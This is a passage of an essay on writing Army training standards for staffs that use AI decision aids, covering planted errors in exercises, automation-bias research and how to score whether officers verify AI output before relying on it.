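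This approach makes scoring easier and is reasonable for tasks such as dressing a burn or assembling a bridge, but it would defeat the purpose of a task about judgment. If the staff knew from the conditions that the AI tool's estimate was wrong, the exercise would test whether they could correct it, but not whether they could recognize the error.

Another approach is to score the information a leader collects. In one of the pamphlet's examples, a squad leader plans to clear mines from a route. An evaluator can't see the leader thinking about the plan, but in the discussion of the example, the leader gathers intelligence from the platoon leader and the intelligence officer, including any history of mines or booby traps on that route. This approach transfers easily to AI, because an evaluator can record whether a staff asked where an estimate came from and got an answer before using it.

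In the pamphlet, TRADOC also told drafters to state in a note when a measure requires the performer to choose the correct alternative for the situation. A measure on AI output could therefore list accepting, overriding and escalating as the alternatives. The evaluator would still need to know which one was correct in the scenario.

Use-of-force training often has this structure. In a shoot/don't-shoot drill, trainers present armed and unarmed figures, and the soldier has to fire at the armed ones and not at the others. The trainers decide the right answers beforehand, and the soldier has to work them out. The scores show both kinds of error, so a soldier can't do well by always firing or never firing. A staff reviewing sound and faulty AI nominations would be doing a slower version of the same exercise.

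Planning is harder to score because there may be several good plans. In the Army's military decision-making process, a staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops and compares courses of action, gets the commander's approval and issues an order. Most of these stages leave a product, such as a mission statement, a sketch of each plan, or the order itself. An evaluator can check that the products exist, were on time and agree with each other, but these checks don't show whether the staff recommended the best plan. TRADOC listed "Select a course of action" as an example of a skill, meaning an ability that helps someone perform a single step of a task. This puts the central decision in planning two levels below the task in the Army's hierarchy.

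Some examples use vague words. One sample conditions statement gives a unit "the necessary material" to mark a minefield, and TRADOC's commentary points out that nobody has identified what that material is. Words like "necessary", "timely" and "appropriate" leave the evaluator to decide what they mean. That may be acceptable for minefield markers, because two engineers would probably list similar materials. It is less acceptable for an AI tool that neither the staff nor the evaluator has used for long.

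### Choosing a placement

The best argument for a stand-alone task is that one school would be responsible for it. Planning, targeting and clearing fires involve different specialists, and if each school writes its own measures for AI, a brigade could end up with three different rules for checking the same tool. A separate task would also let units teach what the tool does badly before anyone relies on it in an exercise.

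However, a new task has to be added to the Army's lists. TRADOC required a memorandum signed by the school's commander or commandant to add a critical collective task, and told schools to develop training only for critical tasks. Individual tasks went through a board. Under the Signal Center's regulation, preparation started at least eight months before the board met, the voting members came from operational units, and they saw survey data on how many soldiers performed each task and how hard it was to learn. After approval, the school could begin training the new task immediately if the equipment was available, but it had up to twelve months after the board to update the soldiers' manuals. An AI developer may replace the model several times in those twenty or so months. A task that only a few units could perform might also do badly in the survey.

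Publishing the task would not guarantee that anybody trained it, either. Commanders who lack time for all their mission-essential tasks would have little reason to spend a day on a separate AI task that does not affect their rating.

Adding measures to an existing task is much easier. TRADOC let a school make a minor change to one step and one measure without revising the whole task. The school's commander could delegate approval of the analysis. TRADOC also dropped fixed review dates, so that schools would update a task when the way of performing it changed. If an exercise does not involve AI, the evaluator can mark the new measures N/A.

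Adding measures to existing tasks also assigns the checks to people with the relevant knowledge. An intelligence officer who has read the week's reports can spot a bad estimate of enemy strength, and a fire support officer who knows where the friendly patrols are can spot a dangerous target. Neither could easily do the other's check. Checking AI output probably depends mostly on knowing the subject, and only a little on general skills such as knowing that language models can invent details. If it were mostly a general skill, a stand-alone task would be an efficient way to teach it.

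There is some evidence that AI could also change how a staff works together. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Army's Center for the Army Profession and Leadership, describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which some crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper checklists. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists tended to follow them, and they talked to each other less before deciding than the crews using paper. Hay thinks the same could happen in Army units, although he says the extent of the problem there is unknown. If he is right, it is worth scoring the staff's conversation, which takes place during planning.

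The main weakness of added measures is that a staff can fail them and still earn a high total score. Suppose a planning outline has forty scored measures and two of them concern AI. A staff that failed both would still score 95 per cent, enough for the top band in the scout platoon outline. The drafter can prevent this by marking at least one of the two as critical.

Changing only the conditions requires the least drafting, and the Army has done it before. When units were adopting digital command systems, TRADOC's sample conditions included the sentence "Digital units have performed functionality checks, and systems are operational." The tasks, such as marking a minefield, stayed the same. The Army also has a category called special conditions, for occasional circumstances that make the standard harder to meet, such as wearing full chemical protection or night vision devices. An AI tool could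 be listed as a special condition while it is still unusual. But the drafter has to record how a special condition changes the standard, so even this option may require adding more than one sentence.

The advantage of leaving the measures unchanged is that they test whether the tool helps. A staff that gets a better plan by ignoring the AI would score well, as it should. The disadvantage is that the evaluator only notices a mistake about AI if it damages something on the existing list. A staff could copy a false estimate into its order, finish on time, and get a GO for issuing a complete order.

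Hay's own proposal is closest to changing the conditions. He wants the Army to put AI into wargames and into rotations at its combat training centres, where units carry out large, realistic exercises, and to prepare units for AI that is wrong, slow or unavailable. He compares this to practising with a map and compass in case GPS fails. He also wants controlled experiments that vary stress, fatigue and the pace of operations, and that compare ways of presenting AI output, such as confidence scores and ranked lists. He does not draft a task or a standard, because he wants the Army to find out how soldiers behave with AI before it sets limits.

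That is a sensible order for research, but units already using these tools need something to train on in the meantime. For a planning staff, it is probably best to put the AI tool in the conditions of the existing planning task and add a few measures, at least one of them critical. The two changes have to go together because, under TRADOC's rules, a standard cannot cover anything outside the limits set by the conditions. If Hay's experiments later showed that a measure was useless, the school could replace it without withdrawing the task.

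A small stand-alone task for individuals, such as "Verify an AI-Generated Estimate", could still be useful. It could support planning, just as "Direct the assembly of a Bailey Bridge" supports the repair of a bridge abutment. It would fit poorly with the rule that people perform a task for its own sake, but TRADOC acknowledged "shades of gray" here and noted that an individual task may also be a step in a collective one. An officer could practise it alone in an hour, and the staff's rating would still depend on the planning task.

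### The same duty in other formats

Other organizations divide the information differently, which affects how much of "appropriate" the drafter has to decide. The examples in this table are invented and use the same forty targets.

| Format | Main parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| British training objective | Performance, conditions and standards | Performance: prepare a target list. Conditions: forty AI nominations, reports from other sources, six hours. Standards: every recommendation correct and supported by a report from another source. |
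| Marine Corps training and readiness event | Condition, standard, steps, and an interval for repeating the event | Given forty AI nominations, recommend or reject each one within six hours, using at least one other source. Repeat every six months. |
| Joint task, for forces from more than one service | A task with measures, and a criterion for each measure | Measure: percentage of AI nominations compared with another source before the staff recommends them. Criterion: 100 per cent. |

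The British format is the closest to the Army's, and an American drafter could move a task into it by changing little more than the headings. British trainers also break a training objective into smaller enabling objectives. These can cover knowledge the main task depends on, such as being able to explain which kinds of target the tool often gets wrong.

The repeat interval in the Marine Corps format is useful for skills that fade, but a staff that qualified in January may be using a different AI model in March, with different weaknesses. It would make more sense to require the event again after a major update as well as after a fixed number of months.

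The joint format is the least detailed of the three, since a percentage doesn't measure the quality of the comparisons. But it separates what to count from how much is enough, so the commander responsible for the operation can set the criterion to suit the mission. A commander with six hours for forty targets could require the staff to compare all of them with another source. With twenty minutes, the same commander might set the criterion at 25 per cent and tell the staff to hold back the other thirty. An Army school would have to choose one of those criteria when it wrote the outline.

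## Writing the conditions: planted errors, time limits and tool limits

When a planning task includes an AI tool, what counts as "appropriate" judgment depends mostly on the task's conditions. Suppose a tool estimates that a column of trucks will reach a bridge in four hours, and a staff officer accepts the figure without checking it. This is sensible if the trucks are the brigade's own supply convoy and the Army has tested the tool on hundreds of similar journeys, because the worst likely result is a late delivery. It is careless if the trucks are the enemy's, nobody has tested the tool on enemy movements, and the commander means to use the figure to time a strike on a bridge that civilians also cross. The officer does the same thing in both cases, so an evaluator needs to know the conditions to judge whether it was appropriate.

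The two estimates also require different kinds of knowledge. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack accurate models and direct data. A convoy's driving time depends mostly on distance, roads and speed, while an enemy column's depends partly on what its commander decides. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use AI decision support, which a conditions statement does for an exercise.

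### What the statement must fix

The sample wording below is invented and returns to the brigade staff with forty AI-nominated targets near a town.

| Condition | Sample wording | Effect on what is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and tested uses | "The staff has version 3 of the targeting tool, which recommends targets. The Army has tested it in open country but not in towns." | Nominations in the town need more checking |
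| Stated reliability | "In the Army's tests, 95 of every 100 nominations were correct. Output may contain errors." | The staff should expect about two errors in forty, if the tests resemble the scenario |
| Independent sources | "The staff has patrol reports, drone video from the past six hours and a list of protected sites. None of these comes from the tool." | The staff has no excuse for skipping a comparison |
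| Time | "The commander needs the target list in six hours." | There are nine minutes for each target |
| Workload | "The same staff is also planning a river crossing." | Officers have to decide who checks and who plans |
| Communications | "Division answers questions within thirty minutes." | The staff can refer a few doubtful targets upward, but not all forty |
| Delegated authority | "The operations officer may remove targets. Only the commander may approve them." | An officer who approves a target has exceeded his or her authority, even if the target is sound |
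| Rules of engagement | "Targets within 500 metres of a protected site need division's approval." | The staff has to refer some correct nominations |

People handle recommendations differently from information, so the first row specifies that the tool recommends targets. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. One aid showed the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the aid that made recommendations.

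Workload is the easiest condition to leave out, since an exercise about AI tends to give the staff little else to do. Leaving it out would make the staff look better at overseeing the AI than they are. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people fail to monitor automation properly when other tasks compete for their attention.

CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, so a reliability score from open country is weak evidence of how a system will perform in a town. A staff that relies on the 95 per cent figure for targets in the town has made a mistake, even if the trainers have planted no errors.

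Any unit can read the outline, so it can include a warning that the output may contain errors but cannot list them. The list belongs on a separate sheet for the evaluators, with new errors for each exercise.

### Designing the errors

A planted error is a known fault that trainers put into AI output so they can score how trainees respond. The table gives five types, again with invented examples.

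| Type | Example | What exposes it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | The tool reports twelve tanks at a crossroads where a patrol counted two | The patrol's report | Easy for anyone who reads the report |
| Stale data | The tool places an artillery battery in a wood that it left yesterday | The date of the image, or newer video | Moderate, because the statement used to be true |
| Invented source | The tool cites a fourteenth intelligence summary when there are only thirteen | Trying to open the summary | Easy for anyone who tries, invisible to everyone else |
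| Omitted constraint | The tool recommends a target without mentioning a hospital 300 metres away | The list of protected sites | Hard, because everything on the screen is true |
| Sound reasoning from a wrong premise | The tool assumes a bridge can carry tanks and correctly works out that the enemy's fastest route crosses it | The engineers' report on the bridge | Hard, because every later step is correct |

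Omissions are hard to notice partly because a tool's output directs people's attention. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had people search mammograms using software that marked suspicious areas. Correct marks reduced the number of cancers people missed. But when the software was wrong, people missed a large proportion of the cancers and were more likely to misjudge a mass outside the marked area. A list of recommended targets could similarly lead a staff to check the targets on the list and overlook those the tool left out.

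Trainers can also adjust the difficulty within a type of error, such as by printing an image's date on the map or leaving it in the file's properties. Before the exercise, they should try each error on two or three experienced officers who know that an error exists but not where. If none of them finds it in the time allowed, it is too hard for a fair test. If all of them find it immediately, it is only good for early practice. Real mistakes make good models for planted errors, and CSET wants units to document the flaws they find in AI systems and the mistakes users make with those systems.

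Every planted error needs a correct answer that the staff could have found. A forecast that the enemy will attack on Tuesday is not an error just because the exercise script has the attack on Wednesday. CSET lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions that nobody can answer with full certainty. Trainers could instead plant an error in the evidence for the forecast, such as a wrong count of the bridging vehicles the enemy has moved forward.

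Trainers can insert an error in two ways. They can edit the tool's output before the staff sees it, which works for any type of error, but a staff that asks the tool again may get the right answer. They can also put a faulty document among the files the tool reads. This method suits stale data and wrong premises, and the error should reappear if the staff asks again, though the tool may ignore the document. With either method, a language model may add errors nobody planned, so evaluators should read the output beforehand where they can and give credit to a staff that catches an error the evaluators missed.

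Planted errors are false military information, so trainers have to keep them away from real operations. The exercise should run on a separate copy of the tool, with files marked as exercise material and, if possible, invented places and units. One person should hold the full list of errors, delete each one afterwards and tell the staff what was false before they go home. These precautions matter more with a language model that searches a unit's shared files, because it could find a forgotten document months later and present its contents as fact. Trainers should never plant errors in anything that keeps people safe during the exercise, such as the boundaries of a firing range or the routes of real aircraft.

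### What practice with a failing tool does

Warning people that a tool can fail seems to help much less than letting them see it fail. Some of the best evidence comes from psychologists in Berlin who had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid alerted the students to faults, such as a leaking valve, and diagnosed the cause. The students could check the aid by looking at tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

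Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, warned all 24 students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the other half. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen misses in training.

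The same training made no difference when the aid failed in another way, by giving a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, in almost equal numbers from both groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Practice with false facts may therefore do little to help a staff notice an omitted constraint, so units should practise on every type of planted error.

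A larger experiment looked only at wrong diagnoses. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey warned 88 students to always cross-check the aid. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end. Of those who had received the early one, 4.5 per cent followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4 per cent of the others. Whether the aid had given five or twenty correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

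The case for planting errors in training is good, but the experiments were small, the participants were students, and the tests came on the same day as the failures. The experiments don't show whether the effect would last until a unit's next exercise, let alone a deployment. In the earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues cite, the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21 to 75 per cent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice uncritically. The Berlin results are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some trained students still made the error. Five of the eleven people who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the larger experiment had opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong.

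A failure during the test also changes how people behave for the rest of it. In the smaller experiment, the aid missed another fault soon after the tenth, and this time only 22 per cent of the students who had not practised with misses overlooked it, evidently because they had learned from the first one. In a scored exercise, the first planted error is therefore the best measure of how the staff normally works, because the staff is already suspicious when later errors appear. Evaluators should record the first error separately, and trainers should choose it carefully.

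### How many errors to plant

If the tool is good, planting errors at its real error rate produces too few to test the trainee. If 2 per cent of its nominations are wrong and the errors are independent, a set of forty will contain 0.8 errors on average and has a 45 per cent chance of containing none. A score based on one or two errors is largely luck, and it would take about 500 nominations to produce ten.

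People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

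Epping and colleagues took the majority vote of seven students for each image, and at the 10 per cent rate the groups appeared to miss even more than individuals did. If each person has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, the majority of a group of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. So three officers who look at the same screen in the same way are a poor safeguard against a rare error. It is better to give each of them a different source to compare with the screen.

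Some kinds of error can be rarer still. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, a study of millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security, found that players were very bad at detecting items that hardly ever appeared. A staff that often sees false facts but sees an invented source only once a year may likewise miss the invented source. But searching images is a quick visual task, while a staff officer can look things up, so the effect on a staff may be smaller.

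Planting ten errors among the forty nominations would give the evaluators more to score, but it would teach the staff to expect a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time. Suppose a conflicting patrol report turns up for 80 per cent of wrong nominations and 10 per cent of correct ones, since patrols make mistakes too. In the exercise, eight wrong nominations and three correct ones would have a conflicting report, so an officer who rejected every nomination with a conflict would be right 73 per cent of the time. With the real tool, 114 of every 1,000 nominations would have a conflicting report, of which 16 would be wrong and 98 correct. An officer who still rejected them all would be right 14 per cent of the time, rejecting about six correct nominations for each wrong one.

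A presentation published by the National Academies describes two opposite problems with tool errors. A "black swan" is a failure so rare that the typical user never sees it. In the "cry wolf" effect, people trust a tool less than they should and ignore it or switch it off. Even a high error rate doesn't make people fully alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand.

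### Separating practice from scoring

A unit can avoid much of this dilemma by practising with many errors and scoring with few. Epping and colleagues tested something close to this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. They mixed images that came with feedback, where people saw the right answer after responding, with images that didn't. Cancerous cells always appeared in 20 per cent of the images without feedback, but in either 20 or 50 per cent of those with it. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback when the rate in the feedback images was 50 per cent.

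For a staff, this suggests short drills in which about half of the outputs are wrong and a trainer gives the answer after each decision. The scored exercise would then use an error rate much closer to the real one. But the platform gave feedback during the work itself, so the result does not show that a drill would still help days later. Trainers could copy the platform more closely by slipping a few practice items into the staff's routine work during the exercise. People usually miss more targets when targets are rare, but some research has found the opposite, and Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the effect depends on whether people get feedback.

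Another remedy is to score how the staff treats correct output. A set of forty nominations with two errors gives an evaluator two chances to see whether the staff catches an error, but forty to see whether it compares a nomination with another source. In the smaller Berlin experiment, students who later caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, when the aid was still right, compared with 49 per cent for students who accepted the wrong diagnosis.

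To discourage blanket distrust, trainers can also include output that looks wrong but is right, such as a surprising tank position that the newest drone video confirms. A staff that rejects it without checking it would get a NO-GO. Officers could also state how likely they think each nomination is to be wrong, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Epping and colleagues found that asking for probabilities reduced misses too. An officer who writes "30 per cent" also gives the commander a reason to ask for another check.

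### Grading the conditions

The Army's proficiency matrix rates a unit partly on how difficult its conditions were, so the AI conditions need levels of difficulty too. None of the matrix's usual columns is about AI. These levels probably fit best in the operational environment column, which already covers the enemy and surroundings, because an enemy may try to deceive the AI tool. The levels below are one possible scheme.

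| Condition | Practice drill | Standard exercise | Hard exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Familiar, within its tested uses | Familiar, partly outside its tested uses | Recently updated, with an enemy trying to deceive it |
| Planted errors | About half of the outputs, mostly false facts and invented sources | About one output in ten, of all types | One or two in forty, mostly omissions and wrong premises |
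| Answers | After each decision | After the exercise | After the exercise |
| Other sources | On the table | Available on request | Some late, some in conflict |
| Time for forty targets | No limit | Six hours | Two hours |
| Other work | None | Normal | Heavy, with a tired staff |
| Communications | Working | Slow | Down for part of the exercise |
| Highest possible rating | None | P | T |

The number of planted errors falls as the difficulty level rises, because a staff that finds ten errors in the first hour will check everything after that. Finding one omission late in a long run of correct output is harder and much more like working with a good tool. Evaluators can combine the results of several hard exercises to get enough errors for a fair score.

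The other rows make the staff more likely to rely on the tool. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that when tasks were difficult, people were more likely to seek automated help and were more influenced by it. Rare targets remain a problem under time pressure. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) found that people who get only a brief look at a changing road scene often miss rare hazards. In his Modern War Institute article, Hay suggests that a sleep-deprived unit might make far more AI-related errors than a rested one.

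Units should move up only one or two rows at a time, because if trainers change every row at once, they won't know which change caused a failure. Trainers should also vary the quality of the AI. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a method called Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with strong, mediocre and poor AI across increasingly difficult challenges. Trainers could do the same by giving a staff three sets of output for similar scenarios. One set should contain no errors, because a staff that rejects a quarter of correct output has a problem that the other two sets might hide.

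Conditions can be too hard to be useful. Two hours for forty targets leaves three minutes each, which is tight but allows a quick comparison with a patrol report. Twenty minutes would be too short for a scored exercise unless the standard already specifies how much the staff should check.

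## Verification: checking AI output before relying on it

Verification means checking AI output against information from outside the tool before relying on it. To score a check, an evaluator needs to see which claim the officer checked, against what source, before which decision, and with what result.

Suppose a brigade staff is planning a river crossing, and its language model recommends sending the supply trucks through a ford because the water there is 0.8 metres deep. A captain opens that morning's engineer report, which gives a depth of 1.3 metres after overnight rain, and tells the operations officer before he picks the route. The evaluator can record all of this. The same check made after the order went out would not count as verification, because the staff would already have relied on the tool.

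### What does not count as a check

A source is useful for checking the tool only if it could be right when the tool is wrong. The engineer report meets this condition, but another officer's slide doesn't if he copied the depth from the tool. A second language model that reads the same files is also a weak source, since both models may repeat the same outdated report. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that some people check a chatbot's answers with another AI.

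If the tool took its figure from the engineer report, opening the report shows whether the tool copied it correctly, but not whether the engineers measured the right ford. Checking the report is enough for most claims, but for a few, the drafter may want to require a second source, such as a patrol that has seen the ford.

Rereading AI output is a limited check because the tool is still the only source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 American adults answered factual questions with help from a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. Some of the wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is only about half. People agreed with self-contradicting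 answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Rereading therefore catches some errors, but people still accepted most of the answers that contradicted themselves.

Asking the tool again is not much better. Some ChatGPT users interviewed for the same paper became more confident after getting the same answer several times, but a model working from a bad report will probably repeat the mistake. A changed answer is more informative. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had changed the date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, asked more questions and got the right answer. A staff officer who gets two different answers has a good reason to open the source report.

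The tool's own explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. When the fictional model was wrong and gave no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. Explanations also raised agreement with correct answers, so they seem to have made people more willing to accept whatever they read. CSET also warns that language models can fabricate justifications. But an explanation can help if it gives an officer something to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, an officer can easily check an explanation that cites page 2 of the engineer report, but not a fluent paragraph about river conditions.

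### How often people check

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), most participants said they verify what a language model gives them, 38 per cent always and 51 per cent selectively. The other 11 per cent said they never do.

Studies that record behaviour find much less checking. In the experiment with the fictional model, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source link, and participants overall clicked at least one link on 26 per cent of the occasions when links were available. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, and the click rate was only about 12 per cent even with the best system. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a source in Google's AI summaries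 on only 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary (The Decoder, *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*).

Most of these people had little at stake, unlike a staff officer planning an attack. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that the four studies in its sample that found no automation bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Officers may therefore check more than these figures suggest. But the gap between what people report and what they do is a good reason for evaluators to watch the staff instead of asking them afterwards whether they checked.

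Part of the problem is that checking sources takes effort. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted sources, but some admitted that clicking through to them felt like too much work, and some suggested that the tool show the relevant excerpt. Sometimes the output provides no link to follow. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges with language models and found that 31.9 per cent of the qualifying responses contained wording that attributed information to a source, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. The military equivalent would be a tool that cites "recent reporting" without a report number.

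Showing people the model's uncertainty does not reliably fix this. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered hard medical questions with help from a model, half of whose answers were wrong. People who saw an uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning searched the web on about 25 per cent of questions, compared with 34 per cent for people who saw no scores, and clicked fewer links. The scores may have let them judge the answer without leaving the page. No form of uncertainty display made people significantly more accurate.

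Prompts to think first have a better, though imperfect, record. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Is That Clear?* (2026) adds that prompts to deliberate can reduce over-reliance even though users rate them less favourably. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists reminders to verify among the measures that have had little success with clinicians. This may be because a reminder is easy to ignore, while someone who has already written down an answer can compare it with the tool's. A staff could have the intelligence officer write an estimate of enemy strength before opening the tool's. An evaluator can easily see whether that happened.

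### Measuring a check

The table compares four ways to measure checking.

| Measure | How an evaluator would get it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of necessary information opened | List the reports needed to test each recommendation, then count how many the officer opened | Whether the officer took in what they showed |
| Share of claims traced to a source | Split the output into claims and count those the officer found in a report | Anything the tool left out, and errors in the report itself |
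| Time spent | Time each check | Whether the officer was thinking, confused or waiting for a file to open |
| Written rationale | Read the officer's reasons for trusting or doubting the output | Whether the officer did the checking first or wrote the reasons afterwards |

The Berlin experiments with a simulated life-support system, described earlier, used the first measure. The researchers worked out which readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis, usually two to four, and logged which ones the student opened. In the first experiment that Manzey and colleagues report, students opened 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings while the automated aid was working correctly. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using it ordered the wrong repair, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake. Of the 14 students who worked without an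 aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The measure still has some value. In the smaller experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students opened only 60 per cent of the relevant readings on average, and those who opened more were more likely to catch the wrong diagnosis. An officer who never opens the report can't find the error in it, except by luck or prior knowledge, though opening it isn't enough to ensure that the officer finds the error.

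Tracing claims suits language models because one paragraph of output may contain ten claims. It works well for finding false facts and invented sources, but it can't find an omitted constraint, such as the unmentioned hospital in the earlier example, because there is no claim to trace. To find omissions like this, the officer has to go through the list of protected sites and look for any that the output leaves out.

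Total time is the least useful of the four. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI advice in hiring, people warned about system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on one level of the data, compared with 234 seconds for the control group. But they spent longer on the detailed pages, 74 seconds against 48, and clicked on them more. A single total would have hidden this difference, although the averages are only a rough guide because the spread within each group was large. Manzey and colleagues made time a more useful measure by dividing it by the number of readings opened. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down when the readings contradicted it, while those who missed it went at their usual pace.

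Time spent using the tool should not count as verification. In a quiz task reported in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people who relied too heavily on the model kept returning to it, while the others consulted it once and then worked on their own.

Written reasons can be misleading too. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' study reported carefully verifying information through web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half of the yes-or-no questions right, the score expected from guessing.

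Probably the best measure for an exercise is the share of necessary information opened, combined with a question about what it showed. In the larger Berlin experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked students what the readings had shown. Four of the five who had opened everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis could not correctly recall what they had seen, while only four of the 77 who had caught the error had trouble recalling what they had checked. An evaluator could ask the captain, "How deep did the report say the ford was?" After the first such question, the staff will expect more and may start memorizing numbers, so evaluators should ask only about one or two important items.

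### Choosing what to check

Suppose the tool gives the staff 30 recommendations and the plan is due in an hour. If a full check takes six minutes, one officer can check only ten of them in that time. More officers would help, but they have other work, and an intelligence officer can't easily check a recommendation about artillery.

A standard of "checks all output" would therefore make the staff either miss the deadline or only glance at each item, and it could cancel the benefit of the tool. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that requiring human control of a system can undermine the goal of reducing the load on people under stress. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose manual tells pilots to monitor a catapult launch closely but stay out of the loop, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

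The standard has to specify which ten items to check. That choice should depend mainly on the probability *p* that a recommendation is wrong and the harm *c* that would result if it were. The expected harm from leaving an item unchecked is *p* × *c*. The figures below are invented, with harm measured in arbitrary points.

| Type of recommendation | Number | Chance wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost of each | Total |
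|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes near a protected site | 4 | 5% | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Enemy strength and location | 6 | 20% | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Timings for the brigade's own moves | 8 | 1% | 40 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Supply quantities | 12 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 3 |

If nothing is checked, the expected loss is 50.2 points. Assuming a full check catches every error, checking the four strikes and the six enemy estimates removes 44 points, or 88 per cent. The ten items with the most serious consequences are the four strikes and six of the timings, and checking those removes only 45 per cent. The ten most doubtful items are all supply quantities, and checking those removes 5 per cent. Checking ten items at random removes a third on average. Spending two minutes on every item would do better than checking the strikes and enemy estimates only if the short check caught more than 88 per cent of the errors that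 a full check would.

No staff will have figures this exact, and working them out would take time too. At half a minute per item, sorting would take 15 minutes, leaving time for seven full checks instead of ten. Before the tool produces anything, the commander can save time by naming the types of recommendation that need checking. In this example, those would be every strike near troops or a protected site and every enemy estimate the plan depends on.

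The staff should judge uncertainty from signs it can see, such as old data, conflicting reports or an untested use of the tool. The tool's confidence is a poor guide because language models are often overconfident even when they are wrong, as Villavicencio and colleagues point out.

A random check of the remaining items is worth adding if time allows, but finding no errors should give little reassurance. If two of the other 20 recommendations are wrong, checking two at random has a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If ten are wrong, the chance is 76 per cent, so random checks are better at detecting that the whole tool is failing than at finding a single mistake.

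### From a poor standard to a usable one

A poor standard would be "The staff verifies AI output." A usable one for the same hour would be:

"Before the operations officer briefs the plan, a named staff officer compares every recommendation on the commander's priority list with at least one current report that did not come from the tool. The officer records the claim, the source and the result, and can state what the report showed. The staff marks all other recommendations 'unchecked'."

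| Poor standard | Usable standard | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "The staff" | "a named staff officer" | Two officers can each assume that the other one checked |
| "verifies" | "compares … with at least one current report that did not come from the tool" | Rereading the output or asking the tool again no longer earns a GO |
| "AI output" | "every recommendation on the commander's priority list" | The work fits into the hour |
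| No deadline | "Before the operations officer briefs the plan" | The result can still change the plan |
| No result | "records the claim, the source and the result" | The evaluator can compare the entry with the report |
| No test of attention | "can state what the report showed" | An officer who opened the report without taking it in gets a NO-GO |
| Nothing about the rest | "marks all other recommendations 'unchecked'" | The commander knows which parts of the plan rest on the tool alone |

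"Current" is still vague, so the conditions should define it. Six hours might be a reasonable age limit for a report on an enemy column, while a bridge survey could stay current for months unless someone has shelled the bridge.

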